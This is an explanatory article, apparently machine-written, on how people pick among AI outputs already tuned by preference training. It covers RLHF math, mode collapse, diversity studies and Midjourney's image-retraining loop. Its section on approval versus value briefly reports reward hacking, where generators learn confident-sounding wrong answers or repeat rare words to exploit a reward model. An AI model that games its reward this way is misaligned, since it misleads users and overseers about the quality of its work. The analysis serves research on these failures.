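# Human choice among AI outputs already optimized for approval

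## How people come to choose among options already tuned to be chosen

Many AI systems give a person several outputs to choose from. Chatbots write alternative drafts, image generators return sets of pictures, and research tools list ideas. Often the developer has also trained the system on people's earlier choices. The person is then selecting by a standard that training has already applied, and it is not obvious what this second selection adds.

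Someone who has to turn down a cousin's wedding invitation might ask a chatbot for three draft replies and send the one that sounds kindest. The model that writes the drafts is the generator, and the three drafts are the option set. All three are probably courteous, fluent, relevant and complete, because training had made bad drafts rare months earlier, with help from people who knew nothing about this invitation.

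### From labelers' rankings to three polite drafts

A chatbot's generator starts as a language model that predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that several next words are usually plausible, so the model chooses among them partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. This randomness makes the options vary but does not make them good.

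*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. They first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then, for some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any model of their preferences has to allow for disagreement.

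From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, higher for outputs that people are likelier to prefer. A standard way to link such scores to actual picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in this form:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

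Here r(A) is the score of output A. The chance that one output beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring output wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these chances, so a score has no natural zero and cannot show that an answer is good in any absolute sense. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on this kind of training, likewise says that the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternatives beside it, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

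In the last stage, the generator answers a further set of prompts, about 31,000 in the InstructGPT work. The reward model scores each answer, so no labelers are needed. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Reward alone would push the generator too far. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best way to maximize reward, with nothing to hold training back, is to put all the probability on the single highest-scoring output. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the generator's probabilities move away from where they started. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / original probability)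 over the outputs of the new generator. A constant, β, sets the price of each unit of movement. The generator that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has an exact form:

new(y | x) = original(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an output, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the original generator's probability of producing an output by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. The smaller β is, the faster this factor grows.

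Suppose the original generator writes a curt refusal 60% of the time, a plain one 30% and a warm one 10%, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Refusal | Reward | Original generator | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| Plain | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Warm | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% |

The formula only multiplies the original generator's probabilities, so an output that the generator would never write stays at zero probability, however much people would have liked it. Two outputs with equal rewards also keep their relative odds. If a warm refusal that mentions the cousin's dress and one that mentions the journey earn the same score, training should not change those odds. In theory, then, RLHF removes only differences in reward, but real training approximates the formula and can lose variety that the formula would keep.

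The reward need not come from human preferences. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to checkable rewards, such as a point for a correct answer; only the source of r changes. Developers now combine several standards. Anthropic describes the later training of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as aiming at the values in a written constitution. Human preference is therefore one of several influences on how a current chatbot is tuned, and outsiders seldom know how much weight it has. Lambert notes that even the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models' preference data is unknown.

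The pipeline also runs in a loop. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new comparisons of the improved generator's outputs and use them to train a new reward model, though most of their comparisons came from models that had only imitated the labelers' own answers. According to Lambert, developers commonly assume that comparisons help most when the outputs come from the current family of models. Like the person with the invitation, labelers in later rounds choose among outputs that earlier choices have shaped.

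Ordinary users supply comparisons too. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which one the user prefers, and Google's *Feedback policies* describes a similar side-by-side vote in Google AI Studio. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that people who have opted out of training can still give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that this feedback covers the entire conversation. Lambert says that whether a company trains on such votes or only uses them to compare models depends on the product. Many choices leave no such record. If a person copies a draft into an email and says nothing more to the chatbot, the developer may never learn which draft they chose.

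### Selection in advance and selection on the spot

In RLHF, labelers compare outputs once, and training makes the generator produce drafts like the ones they chose, so later users receive such drafts without anyone comparing outputs again. This is amortized selection, meaning selection done in advance by training the generator on past human choices so that it produces what people tend to pick. The term "amortized" comes from statistics. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts direct optimizers, which look for the highest-scoring option in the case at hand, with amortized ones, which learn a general mapping from problems to solutions.

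Live selection is the choice that happens now, among the options on offer. A person can make it, or a scoring model can stand in for one. The simplest automatic version is best-of-n, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define as follows:

draw y₁, …, yₙ independently from the generator, and keep the one with the highest r(x, y)

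Best-of-n does not change the generator. The chance that it selects output y is F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y and G(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. With three draws from the untrained generator in the table, a curt refusal is selected only if all three are curt, which happens 22% of the time. A plain one is selected 51% of the time and a warm one 27%. Best-of-n and RLHF in this sense serve the same purpose, and Korbak and colleagues treat training and filtering at the time of use as different ways to approximate the same target distribution.

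The person with the three drafts is doing something close to best-of-3, with two differences. First, a chatbot that gets one request for three drafts writes them one after another in a single answer, so each draft depends on the earlier ones rather than being an independent draw. Training also rewarded whole answers, including lists of drafts. Second, the person's own judgment replaces the reward model, and this might make a live choice useful.

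Rafailov and colleagues solve the reweighting formula for the reward, which lets them train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. An output's reward equals β × log(new probability / original probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Anyone with access to the generator before and after ideal training could therefore calculate from the probabilities alone which of two drafts the labelers would probably have preferred, before the user reads either one.

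But the user differs from the typical labeler. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and that a labeler who sees only the prompt may misread what its writer wanted. No labeler knew that this cousin hates long messages or that the sender also missed the last family wedding. A choice based on such facts uses information that was not available in training. If the sender instead picks the draft that almost anyone would pick, the choice mostly repeats the labelers' judgment.

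### Approval and value

Everything so far concerns approval, which is how likely people are to pick an output or rate it highly when they see it. Value is how good the output is for them. The two usually go together, which is why training on approval is useful, but they can differ. For example, the warmest of the three drafts might promise a visit next month that the sender does not intend to make. That draft would read best but cause the sender the most trouble later. An output's approval error is the part of its approval that does not reflect its value.

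Lambert's *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In another example, a generator can learn to repeat rare words because a quirk in the reward model gives them a high score. These failures occur at different points in the chain. The reward model departs from people's preferences when it favors the rare words, and a person who saw them among three drafts would reject them at a glance. A confident wrong answer can get past the labelers, the reward model that imitates them and the user, because people tend to pick such answers even when doing so is against their interests.

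The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of the law applies it to reward models, which stand in for goals that are hard to measure directly, such as whether an answer is helpful or accurate. The post sets aside a possibility that is central for a person choosing among tuned options, which is that human preferences themselves fail to capture what people care about.

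Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a toy version of the mechanism, in which a measured score is the true value plus independent noise. They use it for the gap between a reward model and the judgments it imitates, but it serves equally well for the gap between approval and value. If value and error both follow normal distributions, an output whose approval exceeds the average by some amount has an expected value that exceeds the average by that amount times

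Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two spread equally, half of any advantage in approval is real and half is error. Selecting for approval still pays under these assumptions, though less than it appears to. For harder selection to make outputs worse, the assumptions have to fail, for instance because the outputs with the very highest approval owe it mostly to error. Whether that happens is an empirical matter, and it need not have the same answer for wedding refusals as for medical advice.

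### Picking from a model that nobody has tuned

People also pick among samples from models that have had no such training. Before chatbots became common, this was the normal way to get good writing from a language model. *Multiversal views on language models* (2021) describes how running GPT-3 several times on the same opening produces different continuations, each of which can be continued in turn, so the text grows into a tree. *Cyborgism*, an essay on using such models for research, recommends working this way with Loom, an interface for exploring the tree. The user generates several branches, cuts those that ramble or go wrong, and continues from the ones worth keeping.

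The essay argues for untuned models because their outputs vary so much. A product for the general public needs its worst answers to be tolerable, but a researcher who reads twenty samples and keeps one cares about the best answer, so a wide spread helps even if most samples are useless. In the arrangement the essay favors, "the human is the only one steering." The model contributes text that is plausible given what came before, and only the person's choices select for what the person likes.

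Even an untuned model has picked up some of what pleases readers, because people wrote much of its training text to please them. Still, no one has trained it to win comparisons, which makes it a useful baseline. Twenty raw samples might include several that ignore the request, a few dull refusals and one good answer, so the person's choice matters a great deal. A weakness for a confident or flattering tone can still mislead the person, but only when they choose. With a tuned model, training has already done much of the sorting, and the same weakness may have shaped the options too.

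### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply to the wedding reply and to each of the eight cases that follow, however different the products are.

Choice requires options that differ, and training that rewards typical winners may make them more alike. In the invented example, the chance that three independent draws are all warm refusals rises from one in a thousand for the original generator to about 29% after training with β at 0.5. This can be harmless if the warm refusals differ in ways that matter to the sender. It is more of a problem under mode collapse, when a generator's outputs bunch around a few similar answers although many good ones exist. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, describes being asked to choose between two ChatGPT answers that were practically identical except for a capital letter.

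A choice is informative to the extent that it tells an observer something new about the chooser's interests. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives one draft a 95% chance of winning, seeing it win reveals almost nothing. Tuning tends to bring the drafts' scores closer together, which makes each pick harder to predict, but a pick can be unpredictable without being informative. For example, someone who hesitates between two equally likable drafts of a message to a cousin reveals something by taking the shorter one because the cousin hates long messages, but not by taking it because it was on top.

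Users' choices can add to errors that training has already introduced. Suppose labelers and users both like confident answers. Training makes confident answers more common, and the user then picks the most confident of those on offer, so the error can grow at both stages. If training has instead made every option equally confident, the user can't select for confidence, and the error stays at the level training produced. Which of these happens depends on how much the options still differ in the features that mislead people, and on whether the user has the same blind spots as the labelers.

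## Asking a chatbot for several answers to an open question

People often ask chatbots for things that have no single right answer, such as a slogan, a story, a name, a metaphor or a note declining a wedding invitation. If they dislike the first attempt, they can ask for another. Each attempt is a new sample from the same model, so if the samples are similar, the person has little to choose between.

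### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this spread on real user questions in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took about 37,000 short queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to pick out 26,070 that allow many reasonable answers. More than half of these ask for creative content, and 15% ask for help with brainstorming. For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 queries and had each of more than 70 models answer every query 50 times, with settings that allow a lot of randomness.

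The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Two answers with the same content have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated answers score close to 0. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. A user who is tired of one chatbot's ideas may therefore gain little by trying another.

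To put a score of 0.8 in context, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers to different queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any two answers to the same question would score higher, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic and usually a format. They took answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all same-question pairs in the original study. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some remains after this correction.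 The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism and describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 mostly newer models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so by this measure the newer models had not become more varied. The researchers then used a language model to record what each of the 750 answers about time compared it to. A river appeared in about 80% of the answers, a sculptor in 18%, a pickpocket in 16% and a weaver in 14%. These shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors, which five of the models did especially often. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85%. Three answers drawn at random from those 617 would all be about rivers roughly six times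 in ten.

People might do the same, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither team has a usable set of human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) includes a small human comparison, for which the researchers themselves wrote eight answers to each of 100 of the benchmark's 1,100 prompts. It also counts answers in a way that is closer to what a user cares about. Two answers count as different only if someone who has read one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names does not count as a new answer. To apply this rule at scale, the researchers trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they labeled by hand. It agreed with human labels on 79% of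 a further 100 pairs, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

The benchmark draws ten answers to each prompt and counts the distinct ones. It also calculates a utility score by adding up the quality of each answer that differs from the earlier ones. Later answers get less weight, on the assumption that a user who has seen one answer asks for another 80% of the time.

| Model | Distinct answers in ten draws | Utility, out of 10 |
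|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The researchers' answers were more varied than those of most of the 20 models, even though they all worked or studied at one institution. Within a model family, larger models tended to repeat themselves more. These models are now old, but the metaphor experiment gives little reason to think the pattern disappeared with the next generation.

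The narrowing can be even stronger when the answer is a single choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered 20 opinion-survey questions in the role of various people, 50 times for each combination of question and role. In 57 of 100 combinations, it gave the same answer all 50 times. Even when instructed to split its answers in given proportions, the model gave one answer more than 94% of the time for every split.

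### Where people disagree

A narrow set of answers would matter less if everyone wanted the same one. To test whether people agree, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 750 answers and each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed, and on some pairs the judgments were split almost evenly among all the options.

A reward model gives each answer one score, the same for every user. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores of six leading reward models with people's average ratings. Over all 750 answers, the best model had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human averages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they dropped the answers with unusually high or low ratings, the correlation fell to 0.35. Among the 75 answers that divided people most, it was 0.20. On the pairs, five of the six models had correlations below 0.25 even before any filtering.

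Part of this decline would happen with any scorer, because the remaining answers have nearly the same average rating, which leaves little difference to predict. The estimate is also rough, since it rests on only 75 answers. The low correlations on the full set of pairs are harder to explain in these ways. They also affect the utility column in the table above, because NoveltyBench measures quality with one of these six reward models, whose correlation with the average ratings was 0.39.

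The disagreement makes an individual's choice among answers useful, because it can reveal a preference that an average over 25 people would hide. But someone who would rather compare time to a candle than to a river can show that preference only if one of the chatbot's answers compares time to a candle.

### How nearly equal scores produce one dominant answer

The reweighting formula from the previous section largely explains why training removes good answers that people like almost as much as the favorite. Suppose the original generator produces four metaphors for time equally often, and the reward model gives them slightly different scores.

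| Metaphor | Reward | Original generator | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.3 | 25% | 64% | 86% |
| Thief | 0.2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Sculptor | 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| Candle | 0.0 | 25% | 3% | 0.2% |

With a reward gap of 0.3, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would prefer the river to the candle only 57% of the time. But training depends on the gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the original generator, and a small β turns a gap of 0.3 into a factor of several hundred. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that even a tiny gap has this effect when the penalty is weak enough.

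The calculation is the same even if the four metaphors are equally good and the reward model's scores differ by chance. In that case, the river metaphor wins because of a scoring error. The weak correlations that Jiang and colleagues found make this a practical concern.

GX-Chen and colleagues go further, claiming in their paper's title that this kind of training "is Designed to Mode Collapse." Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, summarize the claim as the training target having a single peak by construction. Taken literally, this is too strong for answers with exactly equal rewards, since the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged, but that also preserves any imbalance between them. If the original generator wrote about rivers 50 times as often as about candles, a perfectly trained one would too, even if people liked both equally.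 With a small β, several answers can have similarly high probability only if their rewards are almost identical.

The same arithmetic exaggerates majority preferences. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer short replies, 40% prefer long ones, and the original generator writes both equally often. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained generator writes short replies 60% of the time, matching the labelers' split. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth power, so the generator writes short replies 98% of the time. At that β, even a style preferred by only 55% of labelers would make up 88% of the output. Slocum and colleagues (2025) identify this overweighting of majority preferences as a fault of the KL penalty.

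There is also a cause in the labelers themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* links this to findings in cognitive psychology and reports evidence of the bias in preference datasets. A simple way to see its effect is to suppose that an answer's reward includes a bonus of α × log(original probability), so that answers the generator already finds likely get a little extra. If the answers are equally good otherwise, training gives

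new(y | x) ∝ original(y | x)^(1 + α/β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to." Take an original generator that writes about a river 40% of the time, a thief 30%, a sculptor 20% and a candle 10%. With α at 0.1, labelers would choose the river over the candle only 53% of the time. With β at 0.05, however, the exponent is 3, and the four shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Familiar answers were already common, and a barely visible bias makes them dominant.

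If familiarity makes an answer more pleasant to read but no more useful, favoring familiar answers is a case of approval error. Users who share this bias can add to it by picking the more familiar answers, as long as the options still include less familiar ones.

Standard training also doesn't account for someone drawing several answers and choosing among them, because it scores each answer alone. In the example of short and long replies, a short reply pleases 60% of users and a long one pleases the other 40%, so a generator that earns the most reward on every draw writes only short replies. Three short replies still please only 60% of users. A set with both kinds would please everyone, but a long reply gets no credit for improving the set.

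### Which stage of training loses the variety

These explanations concern training on preferences, but that may not be the only cause. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to open questions. The essay first blamed RLHF, but janus corrected it after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had trained it to imitate answers written by people, along with model outputs that labelers had given the highest rating. This weakened the case against reinforcement learning more than the case against selection for approval, because a model that only imitates top-rated outputs also learns to produce what labelers picked.

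Karouzos and colleagues could study each training stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released a copy of the model after each stage. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two versions of the model went through the same three stages with different data, which trained "Think" to reason at length before answering and "Instruct" to answer directly.

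| Change in variety, as a share of the original model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 points | −38 points |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 points | −23 points |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The imitation stage reduced variety the most in both versions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think imitated about 2.3 million examples from only two other models, while Instruct imitated examples from a broader mix of sources. Although Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model, it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety by imitating the broader mix. Preference training then removed much more variety from Instruct, which had more left. When the developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the original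 model, it kept 93% of its variety on average.

The study shows that a model can lose most of its variety before any preference training begins. It provides little evidence about whether training against a reward model of human preferences also reduces variety, because its reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, and AI judges supplied some of the preference pairs.

The lost variety can also be hard to see. On a story-writing task, the Think model's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the original model's, but differed from one another less than half as much in meaning. A reader comparing three of these stories might feel they have a real choice because the sentences look so different.

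### When less variety is an improvement

An untuned model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, so losing some of that variety is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among good ones by using tasks with checkable answers and measuring variety among the correct answers only. On a set of beginners' programming problems, 38% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, so most of it came from removing mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, the figure was 83%, so most of the loss there was a narrowing of good answers.

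Stories are a harder case because there is no correct one. By one measure, the original Olmo model's 16 stories amounted to about seven different kinds, and the fully trained versions' to fewer than three. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. The trained model is better for someone who wants one good story, but it gives someone who wants to choose among several less variety, though the original's variety is of little use if its stories are bad.

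Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models when only high-quality outputs are counted. This is the fairer comparison if bad answers are useless to the chooser. NoveltyBench's results are partly consistent with this finding. The smallest Llama model gives twice as many distinct answers as the largest but has a lower utility score. The smallest Gemma model, however, scores higher than the larger Gemma models on both measures.

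A model's answers can be too varied as well as too similar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both as faults that further training can correct. How much variety is too much depends on the question. Someone who asks for a restaurant open on a Monday wants varied suggestions only if all of them are open that day.

### What users can do about it

The simplest remedy is to change how the chatbot draws each word. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which was meant to allow more unusual words without producing nonsense. It made extreme repetition rarer, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is little evidence about remedies in general, because the human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety.

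Another remedy is to reword the request. In one test, one version told the model it was a poet known for startling images, and another asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Variety clearly rose by the geometric measures. Among answers that a language model could sort by idea, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could be chance, and the share of answers that fit no clear idea roughly doubled. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. Rewording the request seems to shift the model away from its most common idea, but it is less certain that the user gets more ideas worth having.

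Asking for a list is more promising. A chatbot asked five separate times for one metaphor can choose a river every time. A list of five rivers would be a poor answer to a request for five metaphors, so training on whole answers should discourage it. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues report that a related method, asking for a different answer while the earlier ones remain in the conversation, can increase variety.

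*Verbalized Sampling* also has the model state a probability for each answer. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests why this might work. A tuned model may still be able to describe how answers should be distributed, even though its own samples no longer follow that distribution.

It is less clear whether the probabilities add anything to the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many valid ones. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 93% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78%. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered its coverage to 87%. With a small Llama model, the same addition raised coverage from 92% to 94%. Most of the benefit on these questions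 seems to come from asking for many answers together. Open-ended writing might be different because it has no fixed set of answers to cover.

All of these methods assume the model can still produce the missing answers when someone asks. Dierking and colleagues show that this ability can also decline. They trained three models on everyday dilemmas in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, support different reasonable choices, and rewarded only one side. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer belonged to it. A user who asks such a model for "the opposite view" might get the same view in other words. However, these experiments were deliberately one-sided, while commercial chatbots train on a mixture of goals.

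Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting and similar methods cannot solve the problem alone, but their experiment only partly supports this. When they stopped the Think model from reasoning before it answered, the variety of its answers did not recover in any task category. This rules out the reasoning step as the explanation, but the experiment did not test asking for lists or rewording requests.

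### What developers can do about it

Developers can act earlier by changing the examples a model imitates. The Instruct version's partial recovery suggests that drawing these examples from a wider range of sources helps. Developers can also change the goal of preference training.

Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, starts from the observation that the KL penalty does two jobs. It charges the generator for losing variety, and it charges it for writing things that the original generator found unlikely. Ordinary RLHF uses the same price, β, for both. Slocum and colleagues set them separately. If τ is the price of lost variety and β the price of unlikely outputs, the best generator becomes

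new(y | x) ∝ original(y | x)^(β/τ) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

When τ equals β, this is the familiar formula. With τ at 1, short replies make up 60% of the output in the earlier example, matching the 60% of labelers who like them, even if β is small. The drawback is that a high τ protects all low-scoring answers, so it keeps plain mistakes along with minority tastes unless the rewards clearly separate the two.

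Dierking and colleagues avoid this by setting the mixture directly. A developer decides how often each perspective should appear on a given kind of question, and training then maximizes reward while staying close to those shares. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives, and training still favors better answers within each one. In their experiments, the method raised reward on one cultural value while bringing the mixture of views on another closer to its target. It needs a judge that can tell which perspective an answer takes, and someone has to choose the shares, which is easier for two sides of a known dispute than for all possible metaphors about time.

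A developer can also diversify the answers shown without changing the model that generates them. Google did this with Smart Reply, which Kannan, Kurach and colleagues described in 2016. It used a model trained on real replies to suggest three short replies to an email. The most likely replies often differ only in wording, so the system grouped replies by meaning and showed at most one from each group. If all the suggestions were positive, it could replace one with a negative reply. Someone invited to lunch could then choose between accepting and declining. That choice matters even if the model predicts replies well, because only the recipient knows whether they want to go.

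## Picking one of four generated pictures

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, generates a grid of four pictures from a text prompt. Someone who types "lighthouse in a storm" picks one of the four to keep. Midjourney's help pages describe four buttons, U1 to U4, that separate a favorite from the grid. Before version 5, these buttons also enlarged the picture, and researchers still call chosen images "upscaled."

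### What happens to the chosen picture

The pictures users pick can influence later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures that users had upscaled. A developer who trains a new generator on JourneyDB is using only the pictures that users picked, without the ones they rejected. Large collections of images from the web also contain generated pictures, many of which somebody liked enough to post. Midjourney pictures are also used to train reward models. The preference dataset described in *HPSv3* (2025) has 1.08 million text-image pairs, and some of the images come from Midjourney.

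Midjourney has not said whether it trains on picks from the grid. Jim Fan, an AI researcher, guessed in April 2023 that it did, because upscales are easy to collect and reflect what the company's users want. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) give the company a broad, permanent license to users' prompts and pictures. They list "favorites" among the information users may provide, but do not mention training on picks. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, part of a university index of how open AI developers are, found no information from the company about training on usage data.

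Midjourney also collects preferences openly. In *V8 Rating Party!*, it asks users to choose the more beautiful image from each pair so that its system can learn what the community wants. *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* used prompts for pictures containing written words, to tune the new version's typography before release. In another announcement, Midjourney says that an earlier round was more about learning what is "bad" and the current one about what is "good."

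These votes affect even people who never rate anything. Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)* explains that a prompt leaves much unsaid and the algorithms fill the gaps with "the combined biases and preferences of our community." Personalization, introduced in June 2024 (Gülen, 2024, *“The” Midjourney model personalization guide*), replaces some of these with the user's own taste, which the system learns from roughly 200 votes and likes. So the four lighthouses come from a system that has learned from many people's choices, whether or not it also learns from the final pick.

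### Retraining on the picks

Ferbach and colleagues work out what would happen if developers kept retraining a generator on pictures that people had picked from its own output. In each round of their model, the generator first produces K pictures independently. A person then picks one according to a version of the Bradley-Terry formula for more than two options:

P(pick xₖ) = exp(r(xₖ)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K)))

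Here r(x) is the reward that people attach to picture x, so no reward model is involved. The developer trains the next generator to imitate the pictures people pick. The developer never learns the rewards and never uses the rejected pictures.

If the new generator imitates the picks perfectly, each picture's share of the output is multiplied by K times its average chance of being picked, where K is the number of pictures people choose from. This factor is always below K, so when people choose from four, a picture's share can't more than quadruple in one round. As K grows very large, the factor approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the average of exp(r) over the previous generator's output.

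Suppose a generator draws dramatic and plain lighthouses equally often, and exp(r) is 3 for the dramatic ones and 1 for the plain ones. People shown one of each pick the dramatic one 75% of the time.

| Rounds of retraining | Dramatic share, very large K | Average of exp(r) | Variance of exp(r) | Dramatic share, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.75 | 69% |
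| 2 | 90% | 2.8 | 0.36 | 84% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.14 | 93% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 2.98 | 0.05 | 97% |

Choosing from four slows the change but does not alter where it ends.

The average improves by less each time because the gain depends on how much the pictures still differ in reward. With a very large K, the gain is exactly the variance divided by the average, so the first round adds 1/2 and the second adds 0.75/2.5, or 0.3. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

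new average ≥ old average + ((K − 1)/K) × variance / maximum

where all three quantities refer to exp(r), and the maximum is the highest value the original generator can reach. The average can never pass the maximum, so the gains have to run out, and they can run out only if the variance shrinks to zero. In the limit, the generator produces only pictures with the highest reward, in their original proportions.

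As the variance shrinks, users have less to choose between. At the start, 88% of four-picture grids contain both types of lighthouse. After four rounds of choosing from four, only about 11% do, so a user who prefers plain lighthouses can seldom show that preference.

Midjourney would learn little about what makes a picture fail from a vote between two equally polished pictures. Its rating rounds may help with this problem. The company tells users that the images in its V8 round are meant to be plain, boring and sometimes bad, and that labeling "junk" is an important part of the process.

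### The link to RLHF, and what happens to errors

With a very large K, t rounds of retraining multiply each picture's original share by a factor proportional to exp(t × r(x)). This is the RLHF formula from the first section with β equal to 1/t, so the penalty for departing from the original generator weakens with every round. Four rounds correspond to a β of 0.25. A developer chooses β in ordinary RLHF, but in the loop each retraining on the latest picks lowers it, even if nobody intends to move the model further from the original.

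The reward in these results is people's approval, and the proofs don't require approval to match a picture's value. In the previous section, a style that 55% of labelers preferred made up 88% of the output at a β of 0.1. Ten rounds of retraining on people's picks have the same effect, even if the preferred pictures are no better and only look glossier as thumbnails. More picking doesn't correct the mismatch between approval and value, because people apply the same preference in every round.

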